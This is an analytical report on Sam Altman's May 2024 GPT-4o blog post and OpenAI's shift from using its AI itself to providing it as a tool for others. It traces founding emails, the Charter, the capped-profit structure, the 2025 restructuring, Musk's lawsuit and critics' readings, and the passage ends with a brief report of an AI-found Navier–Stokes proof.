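# Sam Altman's May 2024 GPT-4o post and OpenAI's change of plan on who would use its AI

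## What Altman wrote on the day GPT-4o was launched

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched an AI model called GPT-4o. The same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *GPT-4o*, a post of about 300 words on his personal blog. He highlighted free access to the model and a new voice mode for talking with it. In the part about free access, he also wrote two sentences about how OpenAI's plan had changed. Its original idea had been to create AI and use it to benefit the world, but it now looked as if OpenAI would create the AI and other people would use it.

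The post followed the launch event, as Robison reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-4o, a faster model that's free for all ChatGPT users*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces new free model GPT-4o and ChatGPT for desktop* contains an early copy, which differs from the current text only in small slips, such as "compute" for "computer". The two sentences about OpenAI's first idea are the same in both.

### OpenAI, ChatGPT and GPT-4o in May 2024

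OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, because it needed more money for computing than donors would give. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company, in which investors' returns were limited to 100 times the investment for the first round and anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. ChatGPT followed in 2022. By the day of Altman's post, more than 100 million people used it every week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*. Some paid for a subscription, and others used the free tier, which had tighter limits. Developers could also pay to build OpenAI's models into their own products through its API.

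GPT-4o differed from earlier models more in design than in intelligence. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) explained that a single neural network now handled text, images and sound. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had chained three models together, one to turn speech into text, one to write an answer, and one to read it aloud. With GPT-4 in the middle, the chain took 5.4 seconds on average, and the middle model received no information about the speaker's tone. GPT-4o could answer in about a third of a second, roughly the pace of human conversation. On English text and code it only matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, and in his own *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison saw no great leap in "intelligence" (his quotation marks).

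The jump was much larger for people who paid nothing. VentureBeat noted that they had until then been limited to GPT-3.5, an older, text-only model. Altman told them they were getting "the best model in the world", and the claim holds up, though narrowly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, and its *GPT-4o (May 2024)* ranks the model first of the 56 it tracked at release. GPT-4o scored 128, while OpenAI's model from the month before and a model that its rival Anthropic had released in February both scored 126.

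OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a 26-minute livestream led by Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* that the sound kept cutting out during the demonstrations. The voice mode that Altman praised as the best computer interface he had ever used was not yet available, but OpenAI promised subscribers an early version within weeks. OpenAI began rolling out free access to the text and image features that day.

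### Direct delivery and tool provision

Altman's two sentences contrast two arrangements, which this report calls direct delivery and tool provision. Under direct delivery, OpenAI uses its AI to produce benefits, such as a cure or a discovery, and passes them on to the world. Under tool provision, OpenAI gives or sells access to its AI, and other people use it to produce the benefits.

For example, under direct delivery OpenAI would use its own AI to find a new drug and would give the drug away. Under tool provision, a drug company would pay for the AI and find the drug itself. Patients might end up with the same pill, but the drug company, rather than OpenAI, would then choose which disease to treat and who gets the treatment.

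A move from direct delivery to tool provision does not by itself determine whether the tool will be free. A student who uses ChatGPT for free and a bank that pays for the API both fall under tool provision, because each decides what to do with the AI.

### The passage, sentence by sentence

In the first of the two sentences, Altman calls the idea of creating AI and using it "our initial conception when we started OpenAI". A conception is looser than a plan, since it need not include steps, dates or a budget. Altman has since described the early days in a similar way. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published, he wrote that the founders "did not have a detailed sense" of how they would accomplish their mission, and that they sat around a kitchen table wondering what research to do. His "we" also covers a whole group of founders, whose emails may or may not support his account.

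Altman is even less specific about what OpenAI would have done with the AI. He mentions "all sorts of benefits for the world" but gives no example. The drug is an illustration of direct delivery, and nothing in the post shows that OpenAI ever had a drug in mind.

The second sentence opens with "Instead", so Altman means a contrast with the first. OpenAI creates the AI in both sentences, but in the second "other people" replace "we" as its users. The benefits also reach the world less directly. In the first sentence OpenAI makes them itself, while in the second other people make "amazing things that we all benefit from". Altman does not explain how the benefit gets from the people who make these things to everybody else.

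Altman introduces the new arrangement with "it now looks like", a phrase people use to report how things seem to be turning out. A chief executive announcing a decision would more naturally write "we have decided" or "we will now". Altman used the phrase again in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), where he wrote that it now looked like the company had "a shot to succeed at our mission". There it plainly expresses a hopeful guess about something OpenAI does not fully control. In the 2024 post, too, he gives an expectation, and he does not promise that OpenAI will stop using its AI for its own projects.

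The future tense is odd, though. By May 2024 people outside OpenAI had been using its models for years, and Murati said at the launch that users had already built more than a million custom versions of ChatGPT. If "AI" in the passage includes ChatGPT, Altman was describing what OpenAI already did every day as if it were still to come. He may instead have meant something more powerful that OpenAI had yet to build. The company's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Altman wrote only "AI", which fits both readings.

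"Other people" is just as open to interpretation. Robison took them to be developers who pay for the API, while Myers, in *What Comes Next, After Profit-Driven OpenAI Cracks the Intelligence Code?*, thought of other companies, including Microsoft. Altman could also mean ordinary users. The context somewhat favours this reading, because ChatGPT is the only product he names in this part of the post, and he mentions neither developers nor the API. But "amazing things that we all benefit from" sounds like more than a student getting help with an essay. Murati's examples in the livestream fall somewhere in between. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Rolls Out Next Evolution of ChatGPT* (2024), she spoke of professors who make material for their students and podcasters who make it for their listeners.

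The passage sounds more commercial if the other people are developers with an API account, because Altman is then describing OpenAI's paying customers. If they are anyone with a phone, he is describing the free tier.

Altman gives no reason for the change in his post. He does not say what went wrong with the first idea, or who began to doubt it and when.

### Between a free model and a business

The position of the two sentences has encouraged readers to find a reason anyway. Just before them, Altman says he is proud that the model is free in ChatGPT, "without ads or anything like that". He was describing that day's product and did not promise to keep it free of ads, which came later. Just after the two sentences, he writes, "We are a business and will find plenty of things to charge for".

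Altman says outright that money from the things OpenAI charges for "will help" it provide free service to, he hopes, billions of people. Paying customers would therefore cover part of the cost of serving those who don't pay. The word "help" allows for other sources of money, such as investors.

Readers have to infer the rest. The free model is easy to connect with the "other people", because people can't use an AI they can't reach. Connecting "We are a business" with the change of plan takes much more inference. A reader would have to assume that OpenAI needed revenue and therefore customers, and that it dropped its plan to deliver benefits directly because customers want to use the AI for their own purposes. This is a reasonable guess about a company with large computing bills, but the same three paragraphs fit the reverse order equally well. OpenAI may have first noticed that other people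 found more uses for its AI than it could find itself, and then realized that it could charge some of them. One reporter, Akintaro (2024), even wrote in *OpenAI says new ChatGPT-4o is free for all users globally* that the launch might be a sign of less emphasis on profit.

Better evidence that the need for revenue drove the change comes from outside the post. Seven months later, OpenAI (2024) wrote that by 2020 it had to show investors its technology could earn money before AGI arrived, and "so we built our first product". By OpenAI's own account, it began offering tools because it needed capital. This does not show that the same need made it give up the idea of using its AI to deliver benefits directly, since a lab can sell a product and still run its AI on its own projects. OpenAI was also arguing for a new corporate structure when it wrote this, and the need for capital was central to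 that argument.

Altman's sentence "We are a business" was true of the OpenAI subsidiary, but it didn't mention the nonprofit that controlled that subsidiary in May 2024. The subsidiary's operating agreement, in a passage reproduced by the campaign Not For Private Gain, put the company's duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit".

### The mission and the route to it

Altman described an earlier conception and how things now looked, which is a weaker claim than that OpenAI abandoned its original plan. A conception is less firm than a plan, and abandoning one is a decision, which he did not report. "Abandoned" also suggests that OpenAI had given up direct delivery altogether, whereas Altman wrote only about what he now expected to happen. Someone might still conclude from OpenAI's conduct before and after 2024 that the company dropped the idea, but the post is not enough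 to support that conclusion.

Altman did not suggest that OpenAI's purpose had changed. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, gave its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and OpenAI's *About* still includes that sentence. It doesn't specify who would use the AGI. OpenAI could fulfill the mission by curing diseases itself or by giving everyone a tool. The Charter doesn't require OpenAI to build the AGI, either. OpenAI would try to build it directly, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

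Altman called it "a key part of our mission" to put capable AI tools in people's hands "for free (or at a great price)", but the Charter doesn't mention free tools. Murati made much the same claim in the livestream, though she said the tools would be free for everyone and didn't mention a great price. The version in OpenAI's announcement for free users that day was about reaching as many people as possible and left out price. All three statements are interpretations of the mission. The mission sentence is about who should benefit, and each statement adds a way to achieve that, which is to provide people with tools.

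The claim that the mission stayed the same needs one qualification. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to describe its mission every year in a US tax return, and the wording changed several times. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found changes in five of them. (Despite its headline, Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) lists six wordings, which makes five changes.) The return for 2023 still described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, the year in which Altman wrote "We are a business", dropped that phrase and every reference to safety, and kept only the sentence about AGI and humanity. These edits matter for other disputes about OpenAI, but they change little on the point at issue in Altman's post, because none of the wordings settles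 who would use the AI.

OpenAI did change its description of how it expected to achieve its mission. In 2019 it planned to do so "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". This suggests OpenAI would deliver the benefits directly, since it would hold them first, although a generous reader could count access to the AI as one of them. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was working on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had created safe AGI. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) repeated the sentence about AGI and humanity, and described the bigger task as turning AI's capability into "tools people can actually use to thrive".

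## How Altman and outside readers explain the change

Altman gave no reason for the change in his post, but elsewhere, before and after May 2024, he has defended providing AI tools for others to use. He argues that many people with good tools will create more benefit than one laboratory can, and that wide use keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Some journalists read the passage in commercial terms, as a description of the developers who pay OpenAI. Harsher critics see a charity gradually becoming a business, although they write mostly about OpenAI's legal structure and seldom about the post.

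### Altman's case for wide use

On 1 March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch of GPT-4o, Rai (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI in its early days, was suing the company and Altman for putting profit ahead of humanity. OpenAI answered four days later in a statement signed by Altman and four other co-founders. Under the heading "We advance our mission by building widely-available beneficial tools", OpenAI (2024) said it was already providing such tools, which makes the wording "it now looks like" in the May post even odder.

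The co-founders gave the example of Albania, which was using OpenAI's tools to speed up its entry into the European Union by as much as five and a half years. They also said that Digital Green, which works with farmers in Kenya and India, had made farming advice a hundred times cheaper to provide. Lifespan, a Rhode Island healthcare provider, had rewritten its surgical consent forms so that a sixth grader could read them, and Iceland was using GPT-4 to help preserve its language.

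These examples illustrate Altman's first argument well. People who live with a problem can find uses for AI that nobody at OpenAI would have thought of. A laboratory in San Francisco, for example, would probably never have considered Rhode Island's consent forms. But the examples are weak evidence, because OpenAI picked them while defending itself against a lawsuit, the Albanian figure is a forecast, and none of them shows what OpenAI could have achieved by using the same AI itself. OpenAI also wrote that hundreds of millions of people used the free version every day, which is hard to reconcile with its May figure of more than 100 million users a week.

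In the letter to employees that OpenAI published in May 2025, Altman called this approach "democratic AI". He contrasted it with an early view, common around OpenAI, that only a few trusted people should have AI. He now expected people to "build incredible things for each other", and wanted to give them a lot of freedom even where OpenAI did not share their moral views. He added that people wanted far more AI than OpenAI could supply, and serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. Wide access had become an argument for raising more money, and in the same letter he announced the end of the capped-profit structure.

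The argument about power became prominent a year later. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described two possible futures. In one, a few companies hold power by "using and controlling superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In the other, which he thought much better, people hold power "in a decentralized way". Earlier that month, he had written on his personal blog comparing AGI to a "ring of power". Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, quotes his remedy, which was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

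A company that uses and controls superintelligence closely resembles the original idea in the 2024 post, in which OpenAI would create AI and use it. In 2024 Altman presented that idea as overtaken by events. By 2026 he was warning against a similar future, though in the 2024 version OpenAI would have passed the benefits on. He did not mention concentrated power in the 2024 post. The co-founders raised it that March, but only to explain why they had refused to let Musk control OpenAI. Altman may therefore have found the argument about power after he had already changed his mind.

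Soon after the launch, Myers raised the most serious objection to the argument about benefits. He asked what guarantee Altman had that other people would create things that are good for everyone, when many people care more about benefiting themselves, their friends and their investors. He also asked who would decide what counts as a benefit. If OpenAI created the benefits itself, it could at least choose its projects with the mission in mind, but once it lets others choose what to create, it can no longer promise that everyone will benefit.

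Altman granted in the 2025 letter that people would not use all of the AI for good, but he trusted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He gave no estimate to support this. Altman has a better reply in Myers's second question. Myers did not want a profit-driven company to decide what counts as a benefit, and direct delivery would give OpenAI that decision.

### Readings from the days after the launch

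Robison, reporting for The Verge, connected the passage with critics' old complaint that OpenAI had not open-sourced its advanced models, meaning published them so that anyone could run and change them. She wrote that Altman "seems to be saying" OpenAI now focused on offering its models to developers through paid APIs and letting those developers do the creating.

She had good grounds for the part about third parties, since most of OpenAI's examples from March were organizations using its models to serve other people. Altman also told developers on launch day that GPT-4o would be half the price of GPT-4 Turbo and twice as fast.

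Robison's point about payment fits the post less well, because Altman placed the passage in the middle of his remarks on free access. She could reply that "We are a business" is only one line away, and that the people who build things for others are mostly the ones who pay. That would make paid access an important part of the new arrangement but not its focus, so she was right to hedge with "seems".

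Altman did not mention open source either, but Robison's point about it is stronger. Whether people use ChatGPT for free or pay for the API, the model stays on computers that OpenAI controls, so cheaper or wider access would not satisfy a critic who wanted OpenAI to publish the model.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler was friendlier. In *The GPT-4o Asteroid*, he wrote that the passage "sounds a bit flippant, and perhaps it is", but that it was also a great way to put a mission in plain English. He had just quoted three of Altman's paragraphs, so it isn't clear which words struck him as flippant. He may have meant the two sentences that drop OpenAI's founding idea, or the bluntness of "We are a business". He read the passage as a description of the company from then on and did not guess at a motive. Altman's plain-English version did not mention safety, which was prominent in the 2018 Charter.

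A reporter for the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu did guess at a motive. In *OpenAI, which was far ahead, has slowed down*, Qi (2024) wrote that many people thought products like the new voice assistant were "deviating from OpenAI's mission", and that OpenAI's public relations team seemed to have expected the complaint. This would explain why Altman brought up the founding idea in a product announcement. But Qi named nobody who had complained and gave no evidence about the public relations team. A company worried about the complaint might also have preferred to deny that anything had changed, whereas Altman volunteered that it had.

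Others drew similar conclusions from the launch without discussing the passage. Interconnects' *OpenAI chases Her*, for example, described the week as the start of "a new era of product-first competition".

### A drift from charity to business

Musk made the fiercest accusation of drift. In a later federal case, his lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, wrote in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) that no corporation had ever gone from a tax-exempt charity to a $157 billion for-profit. They alleged that Altman had promised Musk a nonprofit that would counter Google's AI lab DeepMind and "decentralize its technology by making it open source", and that Altman and his allies then moved the charity's staff and inventions into for-profit companies for their own gain. If so, Altman's phrase "other people will use it" refers to those companies' customers.

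Musk filed his first suit more than two months before Altman's post, so the suit could not have cited it. The statement of the case that opens the 2025 complaint does not mention the post either.

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates made a more careful case in an open letter. Not for Private Gain (2025) asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The signatories feared that OpenAI would lose its legal duty to put the public first whenever profit and the public interest conflicted, but they did not object to selling tools. They pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

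The letter is relevant to the same question, though it does not cite Altman's post. The signatories argued that the nonprofit would have had to use AGI in whatever way most benefited humanity, which could mean subsidizing access or even handing control to a government body. If so, an organization with a duty to the public would have decided, once AGI existed, whether to use it directly or provide it as a tool for others.

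OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025 and completed a revised restructuring that October. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not for Private Gain, called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and to block a model on safety grounds, but it lost its broader right to govern AGI. The group also worried that people might see making useful AI tools as OpenAI's main way of pursuing its mission. It wrote that this reading would not "meaningfully distinguish" OpenAI from an ordinary AI company. The group was discussing an OpenAI policy submission from March 2025, but the point applies equally to Altman's claim that providing tools is "a key part of our mission".

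OpenAI says it needed the business to reach people. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) called the mission its "North Star" and said it had changed its structure so that AI would benefit "the most people possible", despite competition from companies focused on private gain. OpenAI needed the attorney general's cooperation at the time, so the letter is advocacy. In its March 2024 reply to Musk, OpenAI said that in 2017 he had wanted a for-profit company with himself as majority shareholder and chief executive. This hurts Musk's credibility, but it does not answer the former employees, who did not want such a company.

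A better objection to explaining Altman's passage by the drift is that whether OpenAI is a charity or a business does not determine whether it uses its AI itself. A charity can hand out free tools, and a business can use its own AI to invent a drug and then sell the drug at a high price. Even if OpenAI did drift, that may not be why it now expects others to use its AI. The critics can reply that a company short of money would naturally prefer to sell access, but neither their documents nor the post proves that motive.

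Later comparisons of OpenAI's statements have the same limit. In TechRadar's *'We will learn quickly and course-correct'*, Graham Barlow compared the April 2026 principles with a blog post that Altman wrote in 2025. AGI had sounded close in the 2025 post, but in the principles Altman mentioned it only in passing and wrote about distribution instead. Barlow argued that distribution usually means shipping faster and reaching more users, so OpenAI would have to compete harder, which he found difficult to reconcile with the talk of safety. Altman was already stressing distribution in 2024, but Barlow does not cite the May 2024 post. Both documents he compares came after it, so his comparison cannot show when the change happened.

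Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* compares the new principles with the 2018 Charter and finds that OpenAI now describes AI more as a tool. Desmarais makes the same comparison and concludes that OpenAI will no longer honor its Charter promise to help a safer project that is close to AGI instead of competing with it. The new principles do omit that promise. But as Not for Private Gain noted, the attorneys general had made OpenAI adopt the whole Charter in 2025, though not in a form that legally binds it to keep the promise.

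The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether the company had betrayed its mission. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity", while OpenAI argued that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he could not control it. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims.

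The Free Press Journal gave the time limits as three years for claims of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, pointed out that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. OpenAI therefore won without a finding that it had followed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

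### Spreading use and spreading control

Robison hinted at a weakness in the argument about power when she remarked on open source. ChatGPT users decide what to ask, but OpenAI decides what the model may answer, what it costs, how much each person can use it and when to withdraw it. OpenAI could still make all of these decisions if it had billions of users, and each decision would matter more because so many people depended on ChatGPT.

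Altman's own wording reflects this. In the 2025 letter he promised users freedom in "how we let them use our tools" and mentioned usage limits OpenAI had set because it could not meet demand. In the 2026 principles he wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution when it was unsure about harm. He could also imagine periods when OpenAI would give users less power in order to make society more resilient to AI's risks. These policies may be sensible, since few people want a chatbot that will help anyone make a new pathogen, but OpenAI sets them and can change them.

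Altman has a reply in the first of his 2026 principles, "Democratization". "In addition to giving everyone access to AI", he wrote, OpenAI must ensure that key decisions about it come from democratic processes and are "not just made by AI labs". He accepts here that access alone doesn't spread control. But he doesn't say which decisions he means or what the process would be, and "not just" leaves the labs a share in those decisions. In 2025 he had also written that users should make decisions about how ChatGPT behaves, again without saying how they would do so.

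The company is subject to some outside control. The attorneys general can hold the Foundation's directors to their duties, and a Foundation committee can halt a model's release. But when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. These powers mainly concern safety and security, so the company still sets its own prices and most of its usage limits.

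Open-sourcing would spread control further, because people with their own copy of a model can run it without OpenAI's permission. Musk's complaint used "decentralize" in this sense, while Altman's 2026 principles use "decentralized" mainly for broad access. The two overlap a little, since Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to open-source "very capable models", though he did not promise to publish the most capable ones. Open-sourcing is risky, because OpenAI could not take back a published model that turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI once hesitated to release an early model, GPT-2, because it feared the effects on society, a worry Altman now calls misplaced.

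### Where the explanations part

The charge of drift depends heavily on what the founders planned. If they meant OpenAI to use AGI itself on the public's behalf, the company has moved far from that plan. But Altman suggested in 2025 that they had no settled plan for using it, in which case OpenAI had less of a commitment to break, at least on this point.

Altman's argument about power depends more on what OpenAI does now, because his warning about companies that use and control superintelligence would also apply to OpenAI if it kept its strongest AI for its own work. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

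Robison's commercial reading is closer to the truth than the post's wording suggests if free users mostly get a limited sample that steers them toward paying. But it misses a good part of what Altman meant if subscriptions and ads help pay for free access without making the free tier much worse.

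## Whether the founders planned to use the AI themselves, and whether OpenAI still does

The founders' emails partly support what Altman wrote in 2024 about OpenAI's "initial conception". In 2015 he expected OpenAI to build a general AI and keep some say in how it was used. But he also wanted the AI to empower individuals, which is close to the arrangement he presented as new in 2024. OpenAI now mainly supplies tools, but in 2026 it also ran its own AI on famous mathematical problems and published the answers.

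### The emails and announcement of 2015 and 2016

On 25 May 2015 Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman then ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested using a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. On 24 June he sent a fuller proposal, a court exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He wrote that the mission would be "to create the first general AI and use it for ...". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest.

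"Create" and "use it" match the 2024 post almost word for word, but "individual empowerment" fits the post less well. A free cure would make people healthier, but empowering them usually means letting them do more of what they choose, and they would probably need the AI itself to do that.

Altman then returned to the idea of central control. He proposed that a foundation own the technology, which would be used for "the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". The five he proposed were himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He did not say whether the foundation would run the AI or only decide how others could use it. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

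Before OpenAI existed, Altman was already calling a distributed future the safest, so he came to his argument about concentrated power earlier than its absence from the 2024 post might suggest.

Musk and Altman worked on the opening lines of the founding announcement that December. Musk's draft gave the lab's philosophy as "to disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", and Altman kept the idea in his revision an hour later. In the version now on OpenAI's site, AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied the announcement on the day it came out, and that copy has "as is possible safely". The word "safely" matters a little here, because it gave the founders room to keep a dangerous AI to themselves.

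Otherwise the announcement reads like the plan of a research lab whose work others would use. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish, share any patents with the world, and work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies". The announcement did not mention running an AI to produce cures or discoveries. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy at the time that the AI would be "freely owned by the world" (quoted in Merchant 2024, *AI Generated Business*), which also leaves open who would operate it.

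The best early evidence for direct delivery comes from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Someone had sent Musk an essay arguing that open-sourcing AI could help a reckless group build dangerous AI. Sutskever responded on 2 January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup".

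Sharing the fruits fits a plan in which OpenAI keeps the AI and hands out what it produces. But Sutskever was discussing whether to publish research, and he didn't say what the fruits were. They could include access to a chatbot.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's technology chief, combined both ideas that March in an email with draft answers for a Wired fact checker. He wrote that OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research" and that the most promising path was to use AI "to extend individual human wills". He added that many agents of similar strength could keep a bad actor in check, though he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

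The wording shifted similarly in OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) quotes. The founders had announced that they wanted AI to be widely distributed, but in the returns OpenAI said it wanted to distribute "AI's benefits". The founders apparently didn't think they had to choose between sharing the AI and sharing its benefits. Altman therefore drew a much sharper contrast in 2024 than the founders did in anything they wrote at the time.

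### From the Charter to the capped-profit structure

In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success" because doing so had seemed too hubristic. They now worried that the proposed structure could let Musk become a dictator with AGI. Two years after OpenAI's founding, two of its founders had evidently not worked out what it would do with an AGI.

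The 2018 Charter left open whether OpenAI would use AGI itself or let others use it. OpenAI committed to using "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" to ensure that AGI was used for the benefit of all. It could keep that promise by running AGI itself, by choosing its customers carefully, or by advising another lab that built AGI first. OpenAI also promised to avoid "enabling uses" that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and the word "enabling" suggests that at least some of the users would be outside the company.

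The capped-profit structure of March 2019 was more definite, though only about money. It capped first-round returns at 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, expected to set lower ones in later rounds, and capped employees' returns as well. If it built AGI and made a fortune, everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

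OpenAI expected AGI to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe these people, so most of the wealth would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI did not explain how the nonprofit would spend the money. In a 2022 text message to Musk, Altman defended the cap as a way to "give the AGI to humanity" while raising the capital OpenAI needed, though humanity would have received AGI's earnings rather than AGI itself. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also defends the cap as a safety measure that would make the company less tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit.

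The structure did not specify how AGI would make the fortune. At an event in spring 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI planned to earn revenue. "The honest answer is that we have no idea", he replied, according to the recording that Merchant cites. He said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, "basically we will ask it to figure out a way" to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman admitted that it sounded like an episode of the comedy *Silicon Valley*, but said he believed it would happen.

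This is the clearest early description of OpenAI using an AGI for itself. OpenAI's investors would have benefited first, and the public would have had to wait for the surplus. The AGI might also have advised OpenAI to sell access to it, in which case the company would still have ended up providing AI as a tool for others.

In January 2023, when Loizos reminded him of the remark, Altman came close to saying that this had happened. In the machine transcript, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), he recalls that OpenAI had built something it couldn't figure out how to make money from. He says that after OpenAI released the model through the API, outsiders experimented with it and "figured out all these things to do".

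Altman was already describing the change sixteen months before the GPT-4o post. He said then that outsiders had found uses that OpenAI had not, a reason the post doesn't give. This makes it more plausible that he drew his conclusion from watching customers. It doesn't rule out the need for money as a motive, since he was answering a question about revenue.

ChatGPT, the best-known use of OpenAI's AI, doesn't fit that explanation well because it was OpenAI's own idea. In the same interview, Altman said that the underlying model had been in the API for about ten months before ChatGPT launched. OpenAI kept telling developers that people would want to talk to the model, but the developers "wouldn't quite do it", so OpenAI built the chatbot itself.

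### Why OpenAI gave up the cap

OpenAI needed far more capital than the founders had expected. In October 2019, months after Microsoft invested $1 billion, Altman expected OpenAI to need more than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). OpenAI's profit cap may have started to rise before the company dropped it. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap would grow from 100 to 200 times the investment in just under four years.

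In his May 2025 letter, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many AGI companies. He didn't explain why, but his reasoning was probably that a company that alone had AGI could earn vastly more than it owed its investors, and the cap would determine who got the rest. Competition shrinks that surplus and lets investors take their money to a rival that doesn't limit their returns.

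When the restructuring took effect that October, the Foundation got about 26 percent of the company's stock. Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Imagine that the caps for all investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion (the real total is not public), and that the Foundation's stake stays at 26 percent:

| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26 percent |
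|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better with stock if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company. It does much worse if AGI produces the enormous wealth that the cap was meant for. Altman argues that competition makes that outcome unlikely. If he is wrong, investors will receive trillions that the 2019 structure reserved for the nonprofit.

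### Altman's two accounts of the founding

The May 2025 letter also contains Altman's fullest recollection of what the founders had in mind. It is hard to reconcile with his post from a year earlier, in which he said the founders meant OpenAI to use its AI itself. In the letter, he wrote, "We did not really know how AGI was going to get built, or used." He also wrote that the founders hadn't contemplated products or a business model, and couldn't have foreseen people using AI for medical advice or learning.

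In both accounts, OpenAI started without the business it has now, and Altman prefers a future in which many people use AI to make things for each other. Barchart's *ChatGPT Was Completely in the Realm of Science Fiction* also quotes him saying at a Y Combinator event that the founders had "no ideas for products, no revenue". They spent their time on ideas for research papers and on projects such as video-game AI and robotic hands.

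The accounts conflict over use, because a group that intends to use AGI itself has at least a rough idea of how AGI will be used. They can be reconciled if the conception was only a default, meaning the founders assumed that whoever built AGI would be in charge of it and thought no further. Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 confession and the vagueness of the 2015 email both fit this reading well.

In the letter, Altman also recalled an early view he had left out of the post, that only a trusted few should have AI. He wrote that many people could imagine an oracle that would tell "scientists and presidents what to do". Under that arrangement, OpenAI or somebody else would choose a small number of users, and OpenAI would not necessarily produce any benefits itself.

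Altman attributed this view to people "around OpenAI" and did not include himself. Yet in June 2015 he had proposed that five people, including himself, decide the hard cases. His proposal was milder than the view he later described, because he also wanted AI to empower individuals, but the letter makes him seem less involved than he was.

Altman also had a reason in 2025 to remember the founding as vague, because he and OpenAI couldn't have betrayed a plan that never existed. Musk was accusing him in court of breaking a founding promise, and OpenAI was asking two attorneys general to accept a new structure. Emails from the time support his account that the founders' plans lacked detail, but the founders were firmer that no one person or company should control AGI, and the nonprofit was supposed to prevent that.

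### Proofs and an automated researcher

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about a century of machine work if every agent ran the whole time. The computer-checked proof shows that a fluid in these equations can reach infinite speed even when the outside force acting on it is smooth.

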